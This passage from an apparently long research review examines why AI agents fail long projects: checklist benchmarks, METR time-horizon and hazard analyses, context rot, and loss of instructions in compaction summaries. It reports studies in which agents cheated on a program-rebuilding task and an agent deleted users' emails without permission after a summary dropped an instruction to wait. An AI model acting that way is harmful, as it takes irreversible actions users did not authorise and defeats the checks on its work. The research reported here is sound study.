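To pass a task, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 15.6 items. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, while the other five models each passed less than 40%. Of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items.

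Three models' pass rates fell from about 69% on narrower checks to between 28% and 40% when inherited requirements were also counted. But if a task passes only when every item passes, adding items can only lower the score. An agent that independently satisfied each item 95% of the time would pass 77% of tasks with five items and 60% with ten, even if the extra five had nothing to do with earlier decisions. Lin and colleagues do not report how many items are narrower checks and how many are inherited requirements, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the longer checklist alone would explain.

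A better comparison would test the same requirement in two versions of a task. One version would state it in the current request, and the other would leave it in the background summary or a project file. Both would need the same technical work and use the same checklist, so any difference in scores would come from having to find the requirement and apply it.

The growing difference between models is stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 differed by 0.44 percentage points on the narrower checks and 11.56 on the full checklist. Among runs that passed the narrower checks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed an inherited requirement in 66 of 156 runs and Kimi-K3 in 93 of 157. A longer checklist should have affected two equally able models about equally. Both models ran in Claude Code, so the harness cannot explain the difference.

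Technical skill might still explain the difference between the models' scores. To meet some inherited requirements, an agent must implement a method from a paper in the folder, which is much harder than noticing that the paper applies. In one case, an agent got a failed training run working again but changed the method it was supposed to preserve. Lin and colleagues also chose these three models for comparison because their narrower scores were similar, which makes the models more likely to differ somewhat on other checks.

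If accumulated decisions made each new request harder, performance should fall steadily through a session. Lin and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3 on ten tasks from each of three neighbouring parts of their sessions. The model satisfied 95.9% of items before the middle, 91.6% near the middle and 97.7% after it. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of a steady decline.

### From good subtasks to a finished package

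*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on 11 entire professional projects with 150 subtasks, in areas such as financial due diligence and drug safety reporting. Agents build on their own earlier files while new documents and client feedback arrive. Judges score each subtask when the agent submits it, then score the complete package at the end.

All seven combinations of model and harness scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5 had the best final score, 65.0, after averaging 79.8 on its subtasks. These differences compare average points, so they are not integration residuals. The final assessment also adds checks for agreement between files and readiness for handover, and some serious errors reduce a project's score to zero.

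Those new checks do not seem to be the main reason for the lower scores. The systems averaged from 50.9 to 73.0 on agreement between files and from 56.1 to 74.3 on readiness. They did worse on the quality of the individual final files, averaging from 38.1 to 65.7, even though those checks came from the subtasks. The reused checks may have been the harder ones. Liu and colleagues could test this by comparing scores on the same 1,150 checks at first submission and at the end.

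A file could be correct when the agent submitted it and wrong later, because 64% of the source files arrived after the projects had begun. In one due diligence project, new feedback corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2, in units of 10,000 yuan. GLM 5.2 recorded the correct figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculation, which is a clear failure of integration. Liu and colleagues describe only a few such cases, so it is unclear how much these errors contribute to the lower final scores.

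In a forensic accounting project, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 recovered from an earlier failure. It scored zero on one subtask because it had not submitted a required workbook, but it noticed the omission during the next subtask and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 transactions. Its final score of 84.1 was the highest on that project, although multiplying its subtask scores would have given a prediction of zero.

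### Looking for an integration factor

If models differ in integration independently of their other abilities, integration might appear as its own dimension in a large collection of test scores. Factor analysis and principal component analysis can identify a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in scores. So far, these methods have mostly found a single dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed frontier models' scores on economically relevant tests and found that the main dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation, with no other dimension larger than random data could produce.

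Epoch AI found that its main dimension explained only about half of the variation. Its weaker second dimension, on which Claude models did well, comes closest to an integration factor. The tests that counted most towards it included office work in a simulated company, operating a computer, and the factory-building game Factorio. These tasks all require many connected actions, but also skill with tools. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which makes such a small dimension harder to trust.

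A single dominant dimension is weak evidence against a separate ability, because the result depends on which tests and models researchers include. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which one analysis of 29 models found three factors and another found a strong general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicts as an example of what happens when tests are not varied enough. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a dimension that explained 90% of the variation, but it used only 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, which could hardly have revealed a separate integration ability.

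Mixing old and new models also makes a general factor look stronger. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the single-number model behind Epoch AI's capability index, acknowledges that models probably have several distinct skills.

A better search could follow *AGC-Bench* (2026), which scored 83 models in six areas of creative work and found a common creativity factor that remained after controlling for fluid reasoning. A similar study of integration would need to measure component scores and end-to-end success on projects from several fields. Researchers could then check whether a model with a low residual on one project also had low residuals on the others, after accounting for general capability.

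All the models would have to run in the same harness, and each project's component scores would have to come from separate runs. If every project used the same coding test, a model that got lucky on it would have too high a predicted success rate for all of them, and that error alone would shift its residuals in the same direction across projects.

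## What time-horizon scores measure

Few researchers have run enough whole projects to calculate integration residuals, so the best-known evidence about long tasks comes from METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially since 2019. This growth may reflect steady progress in integrating the parts of long tasks, but that depends on why agents fail long tasks more often than short ones.

### How METR computes a horizon

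Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals, who were paid to attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

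Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues scored every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

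Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

METR now runs each of its 228 tasks six times, and the best models have reached the limits of what this set can measure. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its success rate drops to one half. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview was still the last model on the chart in October, when Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

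The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid timings, for example when too few people succeeded. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

### Why length predicts failure

Agents might fail longer tasks more often because these tasks contain more facts and decisions to keep consistent. Or longer tasks might be more likely to include a step the agent can't do, and one such step is enough to fail the whole task.

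METR's choice of tasks gives some support to the integration reading. METR excludes tasks that split into independent pieces, so later work in a long task usually depends on earlier work. Some failures also look more like a loss of control over the task than a missing skill. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, they attributed 16 to giving up too early and only 7 to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic. In 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model, the most common fault was repeating actions that had already failed. But an agent may also give up because it can't do the next step, so these categories don't establish whether the runs failed from a loss of control or a missing skill.

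METR's tasks are also self-contained, so they leave out an important part of integration, which is respecting decisions made before the agent joined the project. In a separate experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A task can therefore count as long mainly because a newcomer has to learn the code first, so human time is only a rough guide to how much an agent has to keep consistent.

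The tasks change in kind as they get longer, which supports the hard-content reading. Tasks under a minute are single steps, while seven of the tasks that take eight hours are difficult machine-learning research engineering problems. Success rates drop abruptly at about one minute, where METR switches to a different collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

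Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If length alone made tasks hard, this 15-fold increase should have made a clear difference. The integration reading could explain the result if half an hour's work contains little to integrate. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length, as expected under both readings.

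The same analysis gave each model a general ability score. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizon estimates. The upward trend in horizons may therefore reflect general ability, expressed in human hours, with integration as only one component.

### The debate over declining hazards

The shape of the curve seemed to offer another way to find out why agents fail. In Ord's half-life model, an agent's hazard is constant, as it would be if chance slips were equally likely throughout a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this in a blog post by fitting a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

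S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if the shape parameter κ equals 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The estimate for people was about 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their hazards did not fall faster.

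These shapes imply very different success rates on long tasks. Suppose three agents each have a 50% horizon of one hour. On an eight-hour task, the one with a constant hazard would succeed 0.4% of the time, the one with a shape of 0.6 about 9%, and the one with the human shape about 22%. Hamilton suggested that people are better at correcting their errors, so someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

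Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, mainly because the estimated Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He still had doubts, because he had expected Claude Opus 4.5, with its excellent 50% horizon but ordinary 80% horizon, to have a shape parameter closer to the human one, and it did not. The data also could not show whether the Weibull curve or METR's logistic curve was right. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted seven models better than the other, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve.

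If the hazard rate really fell during a task, simple compounding would be wrong, and so would the idea that projects get harder to integrate as they grow. But Hamilton had warned that length and difficulty are so closely linked in METR's data that it is hard to tell which one the curves reflect.

### One curve, opposite explanations

Zhao proved that this warning is correct. Each METR task has a single length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks rather than showing an agent's progress through one task.

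Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. These chances never change during a task, so every task has a constant hazard.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
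|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 10% |

The agent never becomes more reliable during a task, but its success rate on all tasks combined makes the chance of failure appear to fall from 50% in the first hour to 10% in the fourth. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks early on, so the later figures reflect the easy ones.

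The hazard can rise in every task and still appear to fall across the whole set. Suppose the hazard doubles after the first hour, so the agent's chance of getting through the hour drops from 90% to 81% on easy tasks and from 10% to 1% on hard ones. Overall success on two-hour tasks is then 36.5%. Among runs that survive the first hour, the apparent chance of failing in the second is 27%, compared with 50% for the first hour.

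Zhao shows that the same ambiguity affects the curve METR fits. If the curve's slope is below 1, exactly the same curve can come from a falling, constant or rising hazard, given a suitable spread of difficulty among the tasks. A slope of exactly 1 rules out a falling hazard, and a slope above 1 is possible only with a rising one. The slope is below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Zhao estimated slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data but only 1 of 20 in the newer data.

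The Weibull fits have the same limitation. An estimated shape parameter of 0.6 implies only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Neither Ord's original model nor his revision follows from the success curve.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs help because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. In the example with constant hazards, an agent has an 81% chance of succeeding twice on an easy one-hour task and a 1% chance on a hard one, or 41% on average. Its success rate on a single attempt at a two-hour task is also 41%, because with a constant hazard, two hours of work carry the same risk of failure as one hour done twice.

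When the hazard doubles after the first hour, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task is still 41%, but success on two-hour tasks drops to 36.5%. An evaluator can therefore compare the two rates to tell whether the hazard rises or falls on average. It rises if agents succeed in both of two attempts at a task more often than in a single attempt at a task twice as long, and falls if they do so less often.

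Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's data and found no good evidence of falling hazards. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side in any of the main analyses. This does not rule out a decline, but some results for the most capable models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, suggested rising hazards. When Zhao compared runs that METR had launched at different times, the intervals for all five such models in the older data indicated a rising hazard. In the newer data, this was true of three of the five models with enough such runs.

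The result depends on which tasks Zhao included. In the newer data, an analysis of all pairs of runs indicated a rising hazard for nine of ten top models. When Zhao dropped the tasks with estimated times and kept only those that METR had timed with human volunteers or contractors, the number fell to zero.

It also depends on several assumptions. Runs of the same task must be independent, METR's decisions about rerunning tasks must not depend on the results, and the logistic curve must have the right form. Difficulty must vary as much among short tasks as among long ones, and the first hour of a long task must be as hard as a one-hour task.

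The last assumption failed in Zhao's experiments with chains of sums, where models made more mistakes on the same steps when the chain was longer. A similar effect in METR's data would make the hazard seem to rise even if it stayed constant throughout each task. Zhao's results could therefore mean that the hazard grows as an agent works through a task, for example because its errors accumulate, or that longer tasks are harder from the first step. The final outcomes of runs are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

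### Tasks that agents always pass or always fail

Repeated runs also suggest that tasks of the same length differ in ways that largely decide whether an agent succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of runs by one agent on one task, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the agent's chance of success depended only on the task's length. The expected figure is this high because many of the tasks are far too short or too long for a given agent to produce mixed results.

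GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its results should be most mixed on tasks near that length. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

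An agent's chance of success can be above or below 50% on individual tasks at its 50% horizon length. Moss (2026) shows in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that an 80% horizon is similarly ambiguous. It could be the length at which an agent completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The two lengths differ by about a factor of ten.

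This is evidence against the simplest version of the compounding explanation. If agents slipped at random, at the same rate in every task, an agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at a task near its horizon. Faults in the testing software could also make runs agree. Zhao found no sign of extra agreement among runs that METR had launched together, but that test would often have missed a modest effect.

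An agent can fail a task in every run even if it can do each step, because it may fail to integrate the stages every time. In the filter project, the invalid results were in a file with the expected name, so an agent that relies on names would open the wrong file in every run. Similarly, compaction might always drop the same constraint because it looks unimportant when the agent writes the summary. In both cases, an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the agent lacked a technical skill.

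Unanimous results therefore show that the task matters more than luck, but not which feature of the task matters. To find out, researchers could take tasks that an agent always fails, find the step where the runs go wrong, and give the agent only that step with correct inputs. If it still fails, the step itself is too hard. If it reliably succeeds, the cause is either the inputs it produced earlier or the information it had to keep track of during the full task. Researchers could separate these two causes by restoring correct inputs within the full task.

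### Success by type of research task

OpenAI's figures on its own research show how much agents' success can vary with the type of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves finished models to users.

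The hard-content reading predicts that gap of 54 percentage points if both types of task take people about the same time. If the training checks are much shorter, length could explain part of the gap. Even if the tasks are equally long, they may differ in how much integration they require. Someone checking a training run can compare a few measurements with their expected values, whereas someone writing new inference code has to fit it into a large existing system and work within decisions that other people made.

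Success rates can also hide human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covers an earlier OpenAI report, with data up to July 2026. In that report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Reminding an agent of an earlier decision or pointing it to the right file would be doing part of the integration, while fixing a difficult piece of code would be supplying a missing skill. OpenAI could sort the interventions into these two groups to learn how often the agents needed help with integration.

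### A horizon test for integration

To isolate integration, a test would have to vary how much the agent must carry forward from earlier steps while keeping the technical work the same. Each long task could have two versions. In the connected version, the agent would have to remember or look up its earlier decisions and find the current files itself. In the supported version, the evaluator would give it the relevant decisions and correct files at every step.

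Evaluators could then fit a horizon for each version. They would have to use the human time for the connected version in both calculations, because the extra help would also make people faster. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon was four hours on the connected version and ten hours on the supported one. The difference would come from carrying the project forward, including the effects of the agent's own earlier mistakes. If both horizons were four hours, the individual steps would be the main obstacle.

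The supported version both repairs bad inputs and removes the agent's need to find and apply earlier decisions. A third version could separate these two effects by correcting the files but leaving the agent to find the decisions.

Evaluators would also need results from within each run. Zhao recommends that they create tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps and record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance. Giving an agent the same task at two lengths is the strongest test, but it isn't essential. When Zhao reanalysed the chain-of-sums experiments as if each problem had been run at only one length, he could still detect the effect of length from the checkpoints in all 200 random splits of one experiment's data and in 76% of the splits of another's.

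METR already repeats its runs, so recording checkpoints would add little work, but writing matched versions of long tasks would take more. The tasks would also need to be well over 16 hours long, because the newest agents would pass most shorter ones, leaving too few failures to compare.

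## Forgetting in long contexts and in summaries

An agent that ignores an earlier decision may no longer have it in its context window, or may have it and not use it. In the filter project, the agent gave the baseline the learning rate it had tuned on the filtered data, although the plan said to tune separately on each dataset. Compaction may have removed that instruction, or the instruction may still have been in the window, 100,000 tokens before the configuration file that the agent had just written and then copied.

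The faulty file looks the same in both cases. One way to investigate is to repeat the instruction just before the agent writes the file. If the agent then tunes separately, it had lost the instruction or stopped taking account of it. If it still copies the value, memory was not the cause.

### Information that is still in the window

A language model produces each new token by giving every earlier token in the window a weight that determines how much it contributes. The weights add up to a fixed total, so each log the agent reads adds text that can take weight away from the sentence about tuning. Text on the same subject can take an especially large share. For example, the configuration file for the filtered data contains a learning rate that the agent could copy directly.

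In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested whether 18 models, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, could find one sentence in a long text, such as the best writing advice from a college classmate. Some versions of the text also contained similar sentences, such as the best advice from a college professor. Adding one similar sentence lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further. Accuracy fell more in longer texts.

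In another test, Hong and colleagues asked models questions about a user's past chats. Every model did much better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it could not find the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although the history included both.

A long context can make a model less accurate even when the model can find the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B did so word for word for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the extra text.

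Du and colleagues then blocked the model from attending to the extra text. Its accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%, so competition for attention can't be the whole explanation. They link the decline to a positional bias that models acquire in training. Earlier research had found that models use information in the middle of a long text least reliably, so Du and colleagues put the facts at the beginning. Hong and colleagues, however, found no notable difference between 11 positions in their sentence-finding test.

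The steepest declines in Du and colleagues' experiments were in small models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the same sums, even with 30,000 blank tokens in between. More recent agents still do worse with cluttered contexts. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of unnecessary tools to agents' contexts on 64 long tasks. Accuracy fell, but less when the agents did subtasks in fresh context windows. Extra tools also give an agent more chances to choose the wrong one, so length may not be the only cause.

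### Following the history instead of the goal

A model can also make mistakes in a short conversation because of what it has already written. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models, average performance fell by 39%. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

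In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance dropped even when the instruction came in only two pieces, so a crowded context window can't explain the drop. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer after the user had supplied more facts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected the middle ones. Agents can easily rely too much on early answers in research projects as well, because important facts arrive late. For example, the filter project's agent discovered the leaked test questions only after it had a complete set of results.

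Agents can drift from a goal even when it stays in the context window. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on managing a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it was told to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to sell its high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones.

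Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, but in the hardest setting it failed to sell most of the stocks it should have sold.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions explained little of it. When they cleared the trading history but kept the instructions and the portfolio, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. The agents seem to have been continuing the pattern of their past trades, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments followed their own past errors.

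*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models largely resist drift in the same simulation, but often drift when they continue from a weaker agent's history. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In the filter project, an agent that has spent hours plotting training speed might therefore write a paper about training speed, even though the original question is still in its instructions.

### What a summary leaves out

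Compaction causes a different kind of loss. The table shows how the summary could go wrong if compaction happened in the filter project after the second round of runs.

| In the history | In the summary | What the agent can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the learning rate separately on each dataset, because its best value depends on the data | Learning rate tuned | Whether the baseline needs its own value |
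| The first six runs are invalid because test questions leaked into the training text | Data cleaned and all runs finished | Which of the two results folders to use |
| Count the filter as an improvement only if accuracy rises by at least one point | Goal: find out whether the filter helps | Whether a gain of 0.4 points is enough |

This summary describes the project accurately but leaves out an exact threshold, a warning and the reason for a choice. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes how summaries in general lose specific numbers, exceptions and edge cases before they lose broad patterns.

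*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be completely safe when nobody knows what later steps will need. Two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, "learning rate tuned" could mean that an agent tuned the learning rate on both datasets or only on the filtered one. An agent that has only the summary can't tell which happened. A longer summary reduces the risk but takes up more of the context window.

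The losses can also build up, because each new summary draws on the previous one. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. *CliffCompaction* (2026) proposes avoiding summaries of summaries by keeping the user's instructions and the model's own text word for word for two rounds of compaction and then discarding them. This prevents gradual distortion, but a warning from early in the project eventually disappears.

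### How much compaction loses in practice

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses in long research and coding runs. The agents replicated machine-learning papers, trained small language models, and rebuilt programs that they could run but whose code they could not see. Lowering the token limit made the harness compact more often, and for the GPT models the number of compactions per run rose from at most about two to between 15 and 28.

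This did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38. These replication scores come from only three papers with two runs each, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

Summaries lost rules much faster than performance declined. The program task had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness prompted the model to keep constraints. By model, the average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

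Salle and colleagues explain the contrast by pointing out that an agent can reread unfinished code on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries left out 6.2% of the features that users had requested, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to avoid or leave alone. "Tune the learning rate separately on each dataset" is an instruction about how to work, a kind that summaries often lose.

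In the program task, agents had started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules in compaction can't explain why they started. When the harness removed earlier reasoning before the model wrote its summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found heavier losses. They inserted user instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. In real coding histories, no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions, whereas the summaries in Salle and colleagues' real sessions kept 81%. Wang and colleagues mostly used open models, some of them small, to write the summaries, which may explain much of the difference.

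### Context limits in research runs

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) observed these problems in complete research runs. They took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025, removed the new method from each paper's code, and asked agents to invent and test their own method. An agent using GPT-5 beat the strongest existing method in 1 of 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of the subtasks. Its scores levelled off after about nine hours, and another 12 hours did not improve them.

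Garikaparthi and colleagues think the growing context contributed to this plateau. Later in the runs, agents called tools incorrectly and made things up, and summaries tended to lose important information. But context limits were only one of seven recurring problems they listed, and they did not measure how much each contributed.

At least one of the failures they describe looks more like poor judgement than forgetting. Claude Code had started a training job whose log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noticed that the time was stuck. It concluded that the output was probably delayed and kept waiting, but the job had crashed. The agent had not forgotten the relevant fact, since it had the log in view and had stated that the time was stuck.

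The newest agents tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Putting the lost fact back in view

Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test of the memory explanation. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. When a message then asked it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. The agent broke that instruction in 37% of the sessions where the summary had dropped it and 8% of those where the summary had kept it.

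The researchers then repeated the step with the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the instruction in the message after compaction. Unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so the missing instruction accounts for more than half of the violations. In the remaining 13 sessions, the agent broke the rule even though it was in the latest message. Distorted summaries may be partly responsible. In one session, the task was to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating the rule does not correct such a description.

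Other experiments put information back in view in different ways.

| Study | What the researchers restated | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Mistral 7B | The facts of a maths problem, in a new short prompt | 35.5% correct | 66.7% | 76.2% with no extra text |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o | Every piece of the instruction, in a final message | 59.1% correct | 76.6% | 93.0% with the full instruction at the start |
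| Wang and colleagues, two-choice questions | A list of the user's instructions, after the summary | About 54% compliant | 93% to 96% | 94% to 98% with the exact instruction restated |

The two-choice questions show that a simple reminder can help a lot when the summary has lost an instruction and the next decision is easy. Agents without the list scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had almost no useful information. Du and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because they both restated the facts and removed the long text.

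Laban and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence that forgetting doesn't explain all of the accuracy models lose in long conversations. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when the complete list of facts opened a new conversation, but 76.6% when the list came at the end of the existing one. The latest message contained all the facts both times, so forgetting can't account for the 14-point difference. The earlier turns, including the model's own premature answers, must have interfered.

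A test on the filter project should therefore include a fresh context as well as a reminder. If the agent copies the learning rate despite the reminder but tunes it separately in a fresh context with the same files and instruction, its history was interfering. If it copies the value in both cases, the cause is probably its judgement or its skill at the step.

Nobody has run this comparison on a whole research project. Salle and colleagues did not restore the missing rules to see whether the agents would behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues came closest when they repeated the detector project. Their agent reread nearly all the instructions on every turn and still ran experiments that were too small.

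## Notebooks, progress files and experiment trackers

In experiments, restating a lost instruction made agents follow it more often, but the researchers knew which instruction to restate. An agent working alone has to remind itself, usually by writing notes to disk and reading them later. If good notes made agents as reliable across a whole project as they are on its separate stages, that would suggest integration is a storage problem rather than a separate ability.

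### Four kinds of record

The simplest record is a free-text log, to which the agent adds a few sentences after each piece of work and which it rereads at the start of a session. In the filter project, an entry about the leaked test questions might read:

> Some test questions appear in the web text, so the first six runs (in runs_a) are invalid. I removed the affected pages from both datasets and repeated all six runs in runs_b. The results table should use only runs_b, but the analysis script still points to runs_a.

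This entry would keep the agent from building its table from the invalid results, if the agent read it before running the script. A log can record a doubt or a reason that nobody planned a field for. But as the log grows, important entries become harder to find.

A structured progress file has fixed fields, which make unfinished work easier to see. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes one for building web applications. In the first session, an agent lists every feature the finished application needs, which came to more than 200 for a copy of Anthropic's own chat website, and marks them all as failing. Later sessions take one feature at a time. An entry for the filter project could look like this:

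```
{
  "decision": "Tune the learning rate separately on each dataset",
  "reason": "Its best value depends on the data",
  "filtered data": "done",
  "baseline": "not started"
}
```

An agent that read this entry would have the information it needs to avoid copying the filtered data's learning rate into the baseline's configuration. A structured file can also hold the plan. Cheng (2026) argues for structured specifications in *CLEAR* because a research paper usually scatters the description of what to build across prose, equations, pseudo-code and evaluation details.

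In a third design, most information passes between steps through shared files. Chen and colleagues call the version in their system, AiScientist, File-as-Bus. Each specialist agent starts with a workspace map that lists the files and their purposes, then opens the ones it needs. It writes its detailed findings to files and returns only a short summary to the lead agent. Agents can add to experiment logs but not overwrite them, while a plan or report has one current version and a stored history. If the filter project's results table had also had one current version and a stored history, the writer would not have had to choose between two folders.

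The harness can also do the rereading. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that operates engineering simulation software. At fixed points, the harness rebuilds the agent's context from files on disk. The files include every failed attempt at the current step, so that the agent does not try the same fix twice.

An experiment tracker links each result to the code, data and settings that produced it. Two of its rows for the filter project might look like this:

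| Run | Dataset | Learning rate | Code version | Accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | Unfiltered, version 1 | 0.0004 | 3f2a | 52.1% | Invalid: contains test questions |
| Baseline 1, repeated | Unfiltered, version 2 | 0.0004 | 3f2a | 40.9% | Valid |

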